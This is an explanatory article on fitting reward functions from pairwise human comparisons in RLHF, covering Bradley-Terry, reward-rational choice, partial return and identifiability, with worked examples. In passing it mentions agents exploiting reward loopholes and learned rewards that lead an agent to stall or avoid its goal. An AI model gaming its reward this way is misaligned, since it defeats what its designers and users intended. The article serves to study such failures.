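# Bradley-Terry preference models in RLHF as a special case of reward-rational choice

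## Learning a reward from pairwise judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. In its standard form, a person called the rater judges which of two pieces of behavior is better. A program uses many such answers to fit a reward function, which gives each step of behavior a number, and the system then learns to behave in ways that maximize the total. Fitting the reward function requires a formula that links rewards to answers, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first applied to problems such as chess results and taste tests. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) places comparisons in a wider family of feedback, where a comparison is a choice between two options.

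Learning a reward from pairwise judgments is useful because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) gives the examples of household robots and self-driving cars, for which success is hard to define formally, and of agents that exploit loopholes in their reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) considers a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple reward function based on its sensor readings would often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. People could demonstrate the task instead, but few can show how a machine with many joints and a nonhuman shape should move. A rater who compares two attempts only has to recognize the better one.

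According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced learning from such comparisons in 2011 and called it preference-based reinforcement learning. The term RLHF came later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues on video games and simulated robots as the primary reference for the modern method. Most people know RLHF from ChatGPT. In current language models, it is one part of post-training, the stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant.

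### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1* defines a **state** *s* as a complete description of the world at one moment. The agent takes an **action** *a*, the state changes, and the agent receives a **reward** *r*, which is a single number. The agent's **policy** is its rule for picking actions. A **trajectory** is a complete sequence of states and actions, and a **segment** is a short stretch of one. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total reward over the trajectory. Many versions discount rewards, so that later ones count for less, but the example below does not.

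*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) opens with a drawing of two short paths in a task where each step has a reward of −1. A version with specific distances helps explain the remaining terms. An agent on a grid starts three steps from a goal square. Each step has a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. In one segment, the agent takes two steps toward the goal and is then one step from it. In the other, it takes two steps away and is then five steps from it. A rater comparing the segments sees only the two steps in each, not what follows.

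Three further quantities describe how good a position or a move is, given what can still happen:

- The **state value** V*(s) is the total reward to expect from state *s* if the agent behaves optimally from there on. Three steps from the goal it is −3, and five steps from the goal it is −5.
- The **action value** Q*(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s*, whatever its merits, and behaves optimally afterward. A step away from the starting square costs 1 and leaves the agent four steps from the goal, so its action value is −1 − 4 = −5.
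- The **optimal advantage** A*(s, a) is Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. For that first step away it is −5 − (−3) = −2: one unit for the wasted step and one for the step needed to undo it.

Worked out for all four steps, the example looks like this.

| Segment | Steps to goal, before → after | Reward | V* before the step | Q* of the step | A* of the step |
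|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 3 → 2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Toward the goal | 2 → 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | 3 → 4 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| Away from the goal | 4 → 5 | −1 | −4 | −6 | −2 |

V*, Q* and A* all depend on the reward function, so someone who does not yet know the rewards, as is normal in RLHF, does not know these values either.

### From segments to a trained policy

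In RLHF, an agent acts under its current policy, which may be random at first, and a program cuts pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories. A rater compares the two segments in each pair, and the program stores the pair with the answer. A learning algorithm then fits a reward function, typically a neural network, to predict the stored answers. The policy trains on this function's rewards through ordinary reinforcement learning, so no person has to score each of the agent's steps. The improved policy generates new behavior, from which the program can draw new pairs.

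Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. The method is practical because the fitted reward function replaces the rater during nearly all of that time. The function's quality depends on the third step, which relies on a formula for how raters answer.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

Let S(A) and S(B) be the **segment scores** of two segments, the quantities by which the rater is supposed to rank them. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the rater prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, as

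P(A ≻ B) = exp(S(A)) / [exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B)))].

The expression on the right is the logistic function of S(A) − S(B), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by 1, and about 0.95 when A leads by 3. Each additional point of A's lead multiplies the odds in favor of A by about 2.72.

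Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula in 1952 for comparing items when no natural measuring scale is available. In one of their examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on different diets (reproduced in Bradley, 1982, *Paired Comparisons*). Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same formula in the late 1920s while rating chess players (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*), but it was named after Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it.

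In the taste test each diet has its own number to estimate. In RLHF almost every segment is new, so the program estimates a reward function instead and computes the scores from that. It searches for the function under which the recorded answers are most probable, which is the same as minimizing the **cross-entropy loss**. For one pair the loss is

loss = −[μ(A) · log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) · log P(B ≻ A)],

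where μ records the answer. If the rater chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are one half. The total loss is the sum over all stored pairs.

In the grid example, suppose that at some point in training the estimated reward is −0.5 for a step toward the goal and −1 for a step away, and that a segment's score is the sum of its rewards. The segment toward the goal then scores −1 and the other scores −2. With this difference of 1, the model gives a probability of 0.731 that the rater will prefer the segment toward the goal. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 (using natural logarithms). If the rater picks the other segment, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.813.

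When a rater chooses the segment the model already favors, the algorithm can still lower the loss by widening the difference in reward between the two segments, and a difference of 2 lowers the loss to 0.127. With a single answer, the difference could grow without limit because the loss keeps shrinking toward zero, but disagreement among raters prevents this. If three out of four raters prefer the segment toward the goal, the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability of that choice is 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of log 3, or about 1.10. The size of a fitted difference therefore reflects how consistently raters chose one segment over the other, and the model uses that consistency to measure how much better the segment is.

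### Christiano and colleagues' experiments

The 2017 work applied this procedure to deep reinforcement learning, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward function. Christiano and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure the agent's performance. In the games, this meant blacking out the score display.

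Raters saw two video clips, each lasting 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds in Atari (25 time steps). The length was a compromise, because longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and with very short clips raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. The clips in a pair almost never started from the same state, unlike the two segments in the grid.

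A rater could choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program recorded a tie as half a preference for each clip and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. Most raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm, though an author supplied the answers for two of the robotics tasks. The experimenters gave raters written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events visible in it. For the Atari games, raters were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left. The experimenters were in effect asking for judgments of a clip's contents, and the formula they fitted likewise assumes that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards inside it.

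The robotics experiments used 700 human judgments per task and the Atari experiments 5,500 per game. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time, and saw less than 1% of the agent's experience. About a quarter of the robotics comparisons, and 500 of those for each Atari game, came from an untrained policy at the start. For the rest, the program prioritized pairs for which several separately trained reward predictors gave differing predictions, but this hurt performance in some tasks.

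Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley-Terry formula itself. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because they reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. If P is the original probability, the adjusted probability is 0.9 · P + 0.05, which always stays between 5% and 95%. In the grid calculation, the prediction moves from 0.731 to 0.708. The effect is much larger for lopsided pairs. When the scores differ by 10, a mistaken answer gives a loss of about 10 under the original formula, but the adjusted formula caps the loss at −log 0.05, or about 3. A few careless answers therefore distort the fitted reward less.

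If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons between such clips therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point. Before training the policy, Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the fitted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all the robotics tasks. The Atari games were harder: agents trained on human answers improved on most of them but failed to get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, they beat the comparison agent trained on the true score because raters tended to favor any progress toward passing other cars. Each result with human raters comes from a single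 run, so small differences between tasks deserve little weight.

As a control, the experimenters replaced the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than the program's, and in some robotics tasks they were only half as efficient. Because the program chooses by summed reward, the control shows that the learning method works when the summed-reward assumption holds, but it is not evidence that people answer that way.

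The procedure also worked on a task with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took one author less than an hour to provide. The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the experimenters collected all comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies. The fitted reward had captured only part of the game, and the agent had reached situations that the early clips did not cover.

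### What the loss leaves open

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in scores between two clips into a probability, but it does not specify how to score a clip. Summing the rewards inside the clip is one natural choice. As Knox and colleagues point out, the loss is under-specified without a complete model of the preference.

In the grid, the same reward function can predict quite different preferences depending on how segments are scored. The true reward is −1 per step and both segments contain two steps, so both sums are −2 and the predicted preference is an even split. If raters instead judge by how far each step falls short of the best available one, the segment toward the goal has a total shortfall of 0 and the other has 4, so the predicted preference is about 98% for the first. Adding the value of the last square to the sum gives −3 and −7, which also differ by 4 and so give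 the same prediction. Training infers the reward function from the raters' answers, so an algorithm that assumes the wrong score can reproduce those answers closely and still return the wrong reward function.

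## Reward-rational choice and the place of pairwise comparison in it

People can reveal what they want from a robot by comparing two of its attempts, demonstrating a task, pushing its arm aside or switching it off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of options, where the person is more likely to pick an option that leads to high-reward behavior. Pairwise comparison is the simplest case. Deriving the Bradley-Terry formula from this general rule exposes assumptions that are hard to see in the formula alone.

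### Options, groundings and the choice rule

Describing a type of feedback in this formalism requires specifying two things. The first is the **choice set** C, the options the person chose from. It is explicit when the person sees the options, as with two video clips, and implicit when the learning program has to assume what else the person could have done. Implicit sets make it possible to learn from options that nobody could list, but if the assumed set is wrong, the program may infer the wrong reward.

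The **grounding function** ψ maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. It is needed because this formalism assigns rewards only to trajectories, and options such as a spoken instruction or a button press are not trajectories.

Let R(c) be the expected reward of the behavior that option c stands for. The probability that the person picks option c* is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · R(c*)) / Σ exp(β · R(c)),

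where the sum runs over every option c in C. This is the Boltzmann choice rule. The **rationality parameter** β describes how reliably the person picks the better option: at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. Some of the feedback types that Jeon and colleagues describe look like this:

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
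| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Press: the robot's trajectory so far, then standing still. Nothing: the trajectory the robot was going to complete |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, each equally likely |
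| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: the robot's trajectory. −1: the trajectory the person expected |

The program learns from a choice by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two candidates are equally likely and β is 1. Under the first candidate, the chosen trajectory's reward is 2 higher than the alternative's, and under the second it is 1 lower. The choice has a probability of 0.881 under the first candidate and 0.269 under the second, so the first candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.77. With neural networks, this calculation over all reward functions is usually intractable, so researchers search only for the function that makes the observed choices most probable. For comparisons, they do this by minimizing the cross-entropy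 loss.

As β approaches infinity, each choice becomes a set of inequalities, r(ψ(c*)) ≥ r(ψ(c)) for every option c. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one across it, the program discards every reward function that favors walking on the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. Inequalities are convenient, but one careless answer can eliminate the true reward function, whereas with a finite β it only makes that function less probable.

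### Deriving the rule from a satisficing person

The exponential form was common in psychology and economics before anyone used it for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, a standard model of human choice, applied to segments. Jeon and colleagues give their own derivation, based on Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of finding the best one.

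They represent a satisficing person as someone whose choices earn, on average, ε less than the best option in the set:

E[R(c)] = max R(c) − ε.

Many probability distributions over the options meet this condition. Jeon and colleagues use the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would assume more about the person than is known.

The standard way to find it is with Lagrange multipliers. Let p(c) be the probability of option c. The task is to maximize −Σ p(c) log p(c) while the probabilities sum to one and the average reward meets the condition above. With multipliers λ for the sum and β for the average reward, setting the derivative for each p(c) to zero gives

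−log p(c) − 1 − λ + β · R(c) = 0.

It follows that p(c) is proportional to exp(β · R(c)), which is the Boltzmann rule. The shortfall ε determines β. A person with no shortfall has an infinite β, and a person whose shortfall equals that of random picking has a β of zero. A larger shortfall makes β negative, which means the person tends to pick the worse options.

The maximum-entropy argument achieves less for pairwise comparison than it seems to, because with only two options the condition on average reward already determines both probabilities, and maximizing entropy doesn't change them. If the trajectories differ in reward by 2 and the person's choices average 0.5 less reward than the better trajectory, they must be picking the worse one a quarter of the time, which corresponds to β = 0.55.

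The Bradley-Terry model also needs the same β for every pair, which a constant ε does not give. At β = 0.55, the average shortfall is 0.5 for a difference of 2, 0.4 for a difference of 4 and only 0.04 for a difference of 10. A common β follows if the condition applies to the average shortfall over all pairs together. Even then, the derivation only makes the logistic curve a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else about the rater, and is not evidence that people's errors follow this pattern.

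### From the general rule to Bradley-Terry

Suppose that a rater sees trajectories A and B and picks A. The choice set is {A, B}, so the sum in the general rule has two terms:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β · R(A)) / [exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))].

Each option stands for itself, which makes the grounding function the identity. R(A) is therefore simply the reward of trajectory A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))].

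Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β · r(A)) gives

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))].

This is the logistic function applied to β times the difference in reward, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score S(A) = β · r(A). In the version that Christiano and colleagues fitted, A and B are short segments, r(A) is the sum of the estimated rewards inside segment A, and β is 1.

### How demonstrations and the off switch differ

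In a demonstration, as in a comparison, the person's choice is itself a trajectory, but the choice set contains every trajectory the person could have produced. A robot with four possible moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, trajectories. In the error-free limit, one demonstration therefore yields about a million inequalities, while a comparison yields one. In the room with the rug, a demonstration does show that the goal is desirable, because the person could have stopped before reaching it.

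Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that a program can rarely optimize over all possible behaviors when this choice set is large and the reward function is not linear. Their alternative ranks only trajectories and segments that the program has observed, and it treats a demonstration as better than the agent's own attempts.

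A person cannot choose a whole trajectory when the outcome of each action is uncertain. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) therefore models a demonstration as a series of separate action choices. It scores each action by a variant of the action value, which includes expected future reward.

Demonstrations give more inequalities per answer, but which type of feedback is most informative depends on how much of it there is. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how far error-free feedback of each type narrows the set of possible reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed it most with five pieces of feedback, but comparisons narrowed it most with unlimited feedback because they can rank trajectories in general, including ones that no good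 demonstrator would show.

Like a comparison, the off switch has two options and leads to the same logistic formula, but what a press implies about the reward depends on the grounding, which the person is never told about. Suppose that every step, including standing still, has a reward of −1, and that a person switches off a robot after two steps when it would have wandered for ten without reaching its goal. In Jeon and colleagues' version, the robot then stands still for eight steps, so both options are worth −10 and the model predicts an even chance that the person presses the switch. Ghosal and colleagues instead let the person choose among all possible stopping times and count only the steps before the stop. Stopping after two steps is then worth −2, against −10 for letting the robot finish.

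### The rationality parameter and the scale of reward

In the comparison formula, β and the reward appear only as a product. If every reward doubles and β halves, every predicted probability stays the same. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine β and the scale of the reward separately, and setting β to 1 only fixes the unit of reward. This choice does not affect the optimal policy, because it only multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.

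The scale of the rewards still matters for training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) rescaled the fitted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 every 100,000 steps because the learning algorithm was very sensitive to their size.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons can reveal about reward. When β is known and raters err exactly as the Boltzmann rule predicts, how often they err reveals how large the differences in reward are. Comparisons from raters who never err reveal only the order of the options, so the size of those differences remains unknown.

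Combining types of feedback changes the role of β. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. Each type of feedback has its own β, but they all share one reward function, so the scale of the reward can absorb one β but not the ratio between two.

Suppose a household robot's owner compares pairs of routes and, three times out of four, prefers the one that avoids the rug. When the robot heads for a vase, the owner presses the off switch nine times out of ten. A program that assumes β = 1 for both types of feedback infers a difference in reward of log 3, or 1.10, for the rug and log 9, or 2.20, for the vase, so it treats hitting the vase as twice as bad. But the owner may be more reliable with the switch. If β is twice as high for the switch as for comparisons, the rug and the vase matter equally,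 and a robot that uses the inferred rewards will make poor trade-offs between them.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives demonstrations their own rationality parameter. It uses the demonstrations to form a rough initial estimate of the reward, then refines the estimate with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found that the same order worked best in simulations where the program chose which type of feedback to request.

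Ghosal and colleagues show that the most informative type of feedback depends on the person giving it. In their simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were the most informative type when β was high for all types, but comparisons were more informative when it was low. A noisy demonstrator chooses among a great many trajectories, most of which reveal little, while a comparison can leave those trajectories out.

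They also found that overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it, because the program then treats mistakes as deliberate choices. If a rater picks the option that is worse by 1, that answer has a probability of 27% under the true reward function at β = 1 but about 0.005% at β = 10. In their experiments, a wrong β could do damage even when the feedback was only comparisons, because the program chose from a fixed grid of 1,000 reward functions and could not freely rescale the reward to compensate.

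The remedy they tested was to estimate β separately for each type of feedback, using feedback that people gave while pursuing a known reward function. In a grid-world study with seven people, deliberately awkward controls made demonstrations hard to give. Estimating β improved what the program learned from those demonstrations, and it helped even more when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small, but its result fits the simulations. The calibration is hard to do in real tasks, where usually no one can tell a person which reward function to have in mind.

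### Experiments that combine feedback types

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of typical situations, and preferences between such descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type in ten environments, mostly robot locomotion and driving. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, and descriptions generally did best, although the researchers note that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

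They then averaged the predictions of all six models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the average matched the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it was no better than the typical single type and sometimes worse.

Averaging does not account for scale, since each model's reward is in its own unit. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fitting a single reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops at once. Each type of feedback has its own probability formula, and some of these differ from Jeon and colleagues' version. For example, the probability of a stop rises with the total amount by which the agent's actions have fallen short of the best available ones.

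Baur and colleagues scored the resulting policies from 0, for random behavior, to 100, for a policy trained on the true reward. Across six environments, policies learned from all four types of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100, while those learned from comparisons alone scored between 47.5 and 92.2. In a grid world with a cliff, joint fitting scored 100 and the average of separately trained models scored 54.9.

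Part of this advantage came from the larger total amount of feedback. With the total held constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the control tasks, but in the grid worlds, spending the whole budget on one informative type was often better. Adding more types can also dilute good evidence. In the Lunar Lander task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four types together scored 93.5.

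Baur and colleagues present it as an advantage that nobody has to set weights for the different feedback types by hand. However, β and the other noise parameters now determine how strongly each type counts. In two of the grid worlds, the researchers tested wrong values for these parameters. With all four types available, overestimating the reliability of comparisons reduced performance by at most a tenth, while overestimating the reliability of demonstrations reduced it by half or more. Both this study and that of Metz and colleagues used only simulated feedback, so they show what a program can recover when feedback follows a chosen formula, but not whether people's feedback follows it.

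Multiplying the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback also assumes that the person did not choose which type to give. Jeon and colleagues note that a person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it reveals something by that choice. In their simulation of a robot near lava, a program that took the choice of feedback type into account inferred the reward more accurately when the simulated person chose the type sensibly. When the type was random, a program that assumed a sensible choice did worse.

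### From whole trajectories to segments

Jeon and colleagues define reward for complete trajectories of a fixed length, but the raters in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments saw only short clips. The formalism by itself does not specify the reward of a clip, and the literature tends not to address this gap. Jeon and colleagues list the 2017 work among their examples of trajectory comparison. They also sketch a new type of feedback, in which a person picks the best segment of a trajectory, and there they simply apply the reward function to segments. Baur and colleagues write that the formula "naturally extends" to segments.

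Scoring a segment by its own summed reward adds two assumptions. The first is that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its single-step rewards, which Jeon and colleagues' definition does not require. The second is that nothing outside the segment affects the rater's judgment. A grounding function could instead map a segment to the complete trajectories that might contain it, for example by including an imagined continuation. The segment's score would then depend on what comes before and after it, and the summed reward would give the same preference only if those parts were worth the same for both segments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that raters' answers are harder to interpret because the segments start in different states.

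The assumption greatly affects what comparisons can reveal. In the grid example, every step has a reward of −1. Suppose an alternative reward function gives 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. Every complete route from a start three steps from the goal then totals 3 more than under the original function. A rater comparing complete routes would give the same answers under both functions, so no number of such comparisons could distinguish them.

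Comparisons of segments can distinguish the two reward functions if raters judge by summed reward. The two-step segments toward and away from the goal tie at −2 under the original function, but score 0 and −4 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, given β, unlimited comparisons of segments of every length determine the reward of every possible step, while unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories do not rule out changes like the one in the example. What the program learns about which individual steps are good is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about how raters score segments.

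### The assumptions in the standard model

The derivation, together with the step from trajectories to segments, shows what the Bradley-Terry model assumes when RLHF uses it in its standard form:

1. The two segments shown are the only options. The formula has no term for a tie or for "can't tell". A rater might also judge both clips against an imagined better performance, much as people reward or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it.
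2. Each segment stands for itself, and not for a longer course of events that the rater has in mind.
3. A segment's score is the sum of the rewards inside it. Without discounting, this treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, as Christiano and colleagues observe.
4. Errors follow the logistic curve with a single β, whoever the rater is and whichever pair they see.
5. Judgments are independent of one another once the reward function is given. The training loss adds up the losses of single pairs, which is correct only if one answer does not influence the next, for instance through fatigue or a standard that shifts as the rater sees more clips.

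These assumptions can fail separately. If raters judge by regret or by bootstrapped return, a model can change only the segment score and keep the two options, the logistic curve and the independence of judgments. A rater may also judge by summed reward, as assumed, and still make errors that no single β describes.

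## Scoring a segment by the reward inside it (partial return)

The standard model scores a segment by its **partial return**, the sum of the rewards at the steps it contains. For a segment A of *n* steps,

S(A) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁.

This sum is called "partial" because it covers only a segment, while the return is the total reward of a complete trajectory. The discounted version multiplies the reward at step *t* by γᵗ before summing, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that partial return is still the most common score in RLHF.

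In the grid example, both two-step segments score −2, so the model predicts a 50–50 split. It predicts the same split for every pair of two-step segments in that grid, as long as neither reaches the goal early. A rater who judged by partial return would answer all these comparisons at random, and no number of answers would show where the goal is.

### The car and the lottery ticket

Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, with two clips of a car driving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out close to crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash has a reward of −50, and nothing else counts. The first clip then scores 0 and the second scores −1, so the model predicts a 73% probability that the rater prefers the first. If the clips ran one step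 longer, the scores would be −50 and −1, and the model would predict an almost 100% probability that the rater prefers the second, so the prediction depends on where the program happened to cut the trajectory.

The same problem affects any task in which most of the reward comes at the end. Two clips from the middle of a chess game both score 0, even if one contains the blunder that loses the game. In a delivery game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, a van earns 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. If neither of two vans arrives before its clip ends, the model can rank one with a slightly higher score so far above one on the best route.

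Partial return has a different weakness when the clip includes the consequence of a decision but that consequence depends on luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000, so buying one loses 1 on average. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket scores 998, and a clip of someone not buying scores 0. The model therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to the rater preferring the purchase, although buying was a bad decision.

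That preference is sensible as a judgment of outcomes, since winning is better than not playing. With partial return alone, the program can still reach the right policy if it also knows the chance of winning and can infer from other comparisons how large the prize is relative to the price, which requires comparisons that reveal the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both preferences based on partial return, which show that winning is better than losing, and preferences based on regret, which show that buying the ticket is a mistake.

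### What it would take to recover the reward

Experiments are needed to tell whether people judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues also study the mathematical question of whether people's answers would be enough to learn what they want if they did judge this way.

To answer it, they imagine an unlimited dataset in which every pair of segments of some fixed length appears infinitely often, with answers that follow the preference model exactly. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits this dataset has the same optimal policies as the true combination. This requirement is fairly modest, because the learned rewards can differ from the true ones as long as they lead to the same behavior. The definition also leaves out practical difficulties, such as small datasets and imperfect optimization.

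Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail this test in three situations, whereas regret passes it in general.

### Risky actions and raters who never err

The first proof uses a task that ends after a single decision. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either a win of *w* or a loss of 10, with equal probability.

If *w* is 11, the risky action is worth (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If *w* is 9, it is worth −0.5, and the safe action is better. But the three possible segments score *w*, 0 and −10, so a rater who never errs prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss in both cases. The two reward functions produce identical datasets but opposite optimal policies, so we cannot tell from the dataset which policy is right.

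In economic terms, the rater's answers provide an ordinal utility function, which only ranks outcomes. Choosing between gambles requires a cardinal utility function, which also measures how far apart the outcomes are in value.

Errors can supply the missing information, because under the Boltzmann rule their frequency depends on how far apart the two scores are. With β at 0.1, the rule predicts the following choices.

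| Choice | Rater who never errs | Noisy rater, win = 11 | Noisy rater, win = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win over safe outcome | 100% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Safe outcome over loss | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The risk is worth taking exactly when the win is further above the safe outcome than the loss is below it. For a noisy rater, this means the percentage in the first row is higher than the one in the second. The program can make this comparison without the value of β.

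It needs a lot of data. With a win of 11, it takes about 4,000 answers to each question for the gap between 75.0% and 73.1% to reach twice its standard error. A more reliable rater makes the task even harder, because mistakes are rarer. At β = 1, the rater mistakenly prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage of noisy raters over error-free ones depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Knox and colleagues call this dependence an undesirable crutch, because the noise term is usually meant to represent human error. If people's errors don't follow the logistic curve, the program's estimates of the sizes of the rewards will be wrong even when their order is right.

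Their simulations suggest that noise does not reliably help with realistic amounts of data. They built small grids with a safe exit worth 50 and risky exits that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. They tested each pair of rewards on ten grids, with 3,000 comparisons per grid. When a win was worth 1,000 and a loss −50, a risky exit was worth 475 on average, yet learning from partial-return preferences produced a near-optimal policy in none of the ten grids, with or without noise. When a win was worth 100 and a loss −1,000, it failed in all ten grids without noise and succeeded in all ten with it. With reward differences this large, the formula predicts almost no errors in comparisons between a win and the safe exit, so there are hardly any errors whose frequency could be used for learning. Learning from regret-based preferences succeeded in every grid.

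Another remedy is to ask the rater about gambles. Skalse and colleagues analyze preferences between distributions over trajectories, which economists call lotteries. The rater compares the safe outcome with an even chance of a win or a loss, rather than with a certain win. An error-free rater accepts this gamble if the win is worth 11 and refuses it if the win is worth 9, so one answer distinguishes the two values, which no number of comparisons between certain outcomes could do.

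Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between lotteries determine the reward function up to changes that leave the optimal policy intact. These changes are to multiply all rewards by a positive number, to alter rewards that the agent can never reach, and to redistribute reward among steps so that the return of every complete trajectory changes by the same amount. Such preferences are hard to collect, because a video clip shows only one outcome and a rater judging a lottery has to see many outcomes or be told the odds. The result also assumes that people weigh those odds correctly.

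Knox and colleagues give a second proof showing that the first failure can also occur in a task with no randomness. In one version, an agent can exit directly for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour to the exit. Every step other than the direct exit has the same reward. If that reward is −4, the detour totals −8 and is the better route. If it is −6, the detour totals −12 and the direct exit is better. An error-free rater who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, preferring every other step to the direct exit and judging all the other steps equal. Comparing two-step segments would solve this problem, but for any fixed segment length, some task with a longer detour causes the same failure.

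### Adding a constant to every reward

The second failure occurs even when raters are noisy exactly as the model assumes. If the two clips in a pair are equally long, as in the 2017 experiments, adding a constant *c* to the reward of every step changes both scores by the same amount, so the comparisons cannot determine *c*.

This is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, because each gains the same amount. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and in those tasks the constant can reverse the optimal policy. In the grid, adding 2 changes the reward from −1 to +1 per step. The direct three-step route to the goal now has a return of 3, while wandering for 100 steps has a return of 100. An agent that maximizes this reward therefore avoids the goal for as long as it can. Yet the new reward function predicts the raters' answers exactly as well as the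 true one.

Researchers usually set the constant by a technical convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the fitted rewards to a mean of zero, and others penalize large values or limit the range with an output function. Knox and colleagues object that these papers don't discuss what the convention assumes about the task. In the grid, a mean of zero would give every step a reward of 0, and the agent would have no reason to go to the goal.

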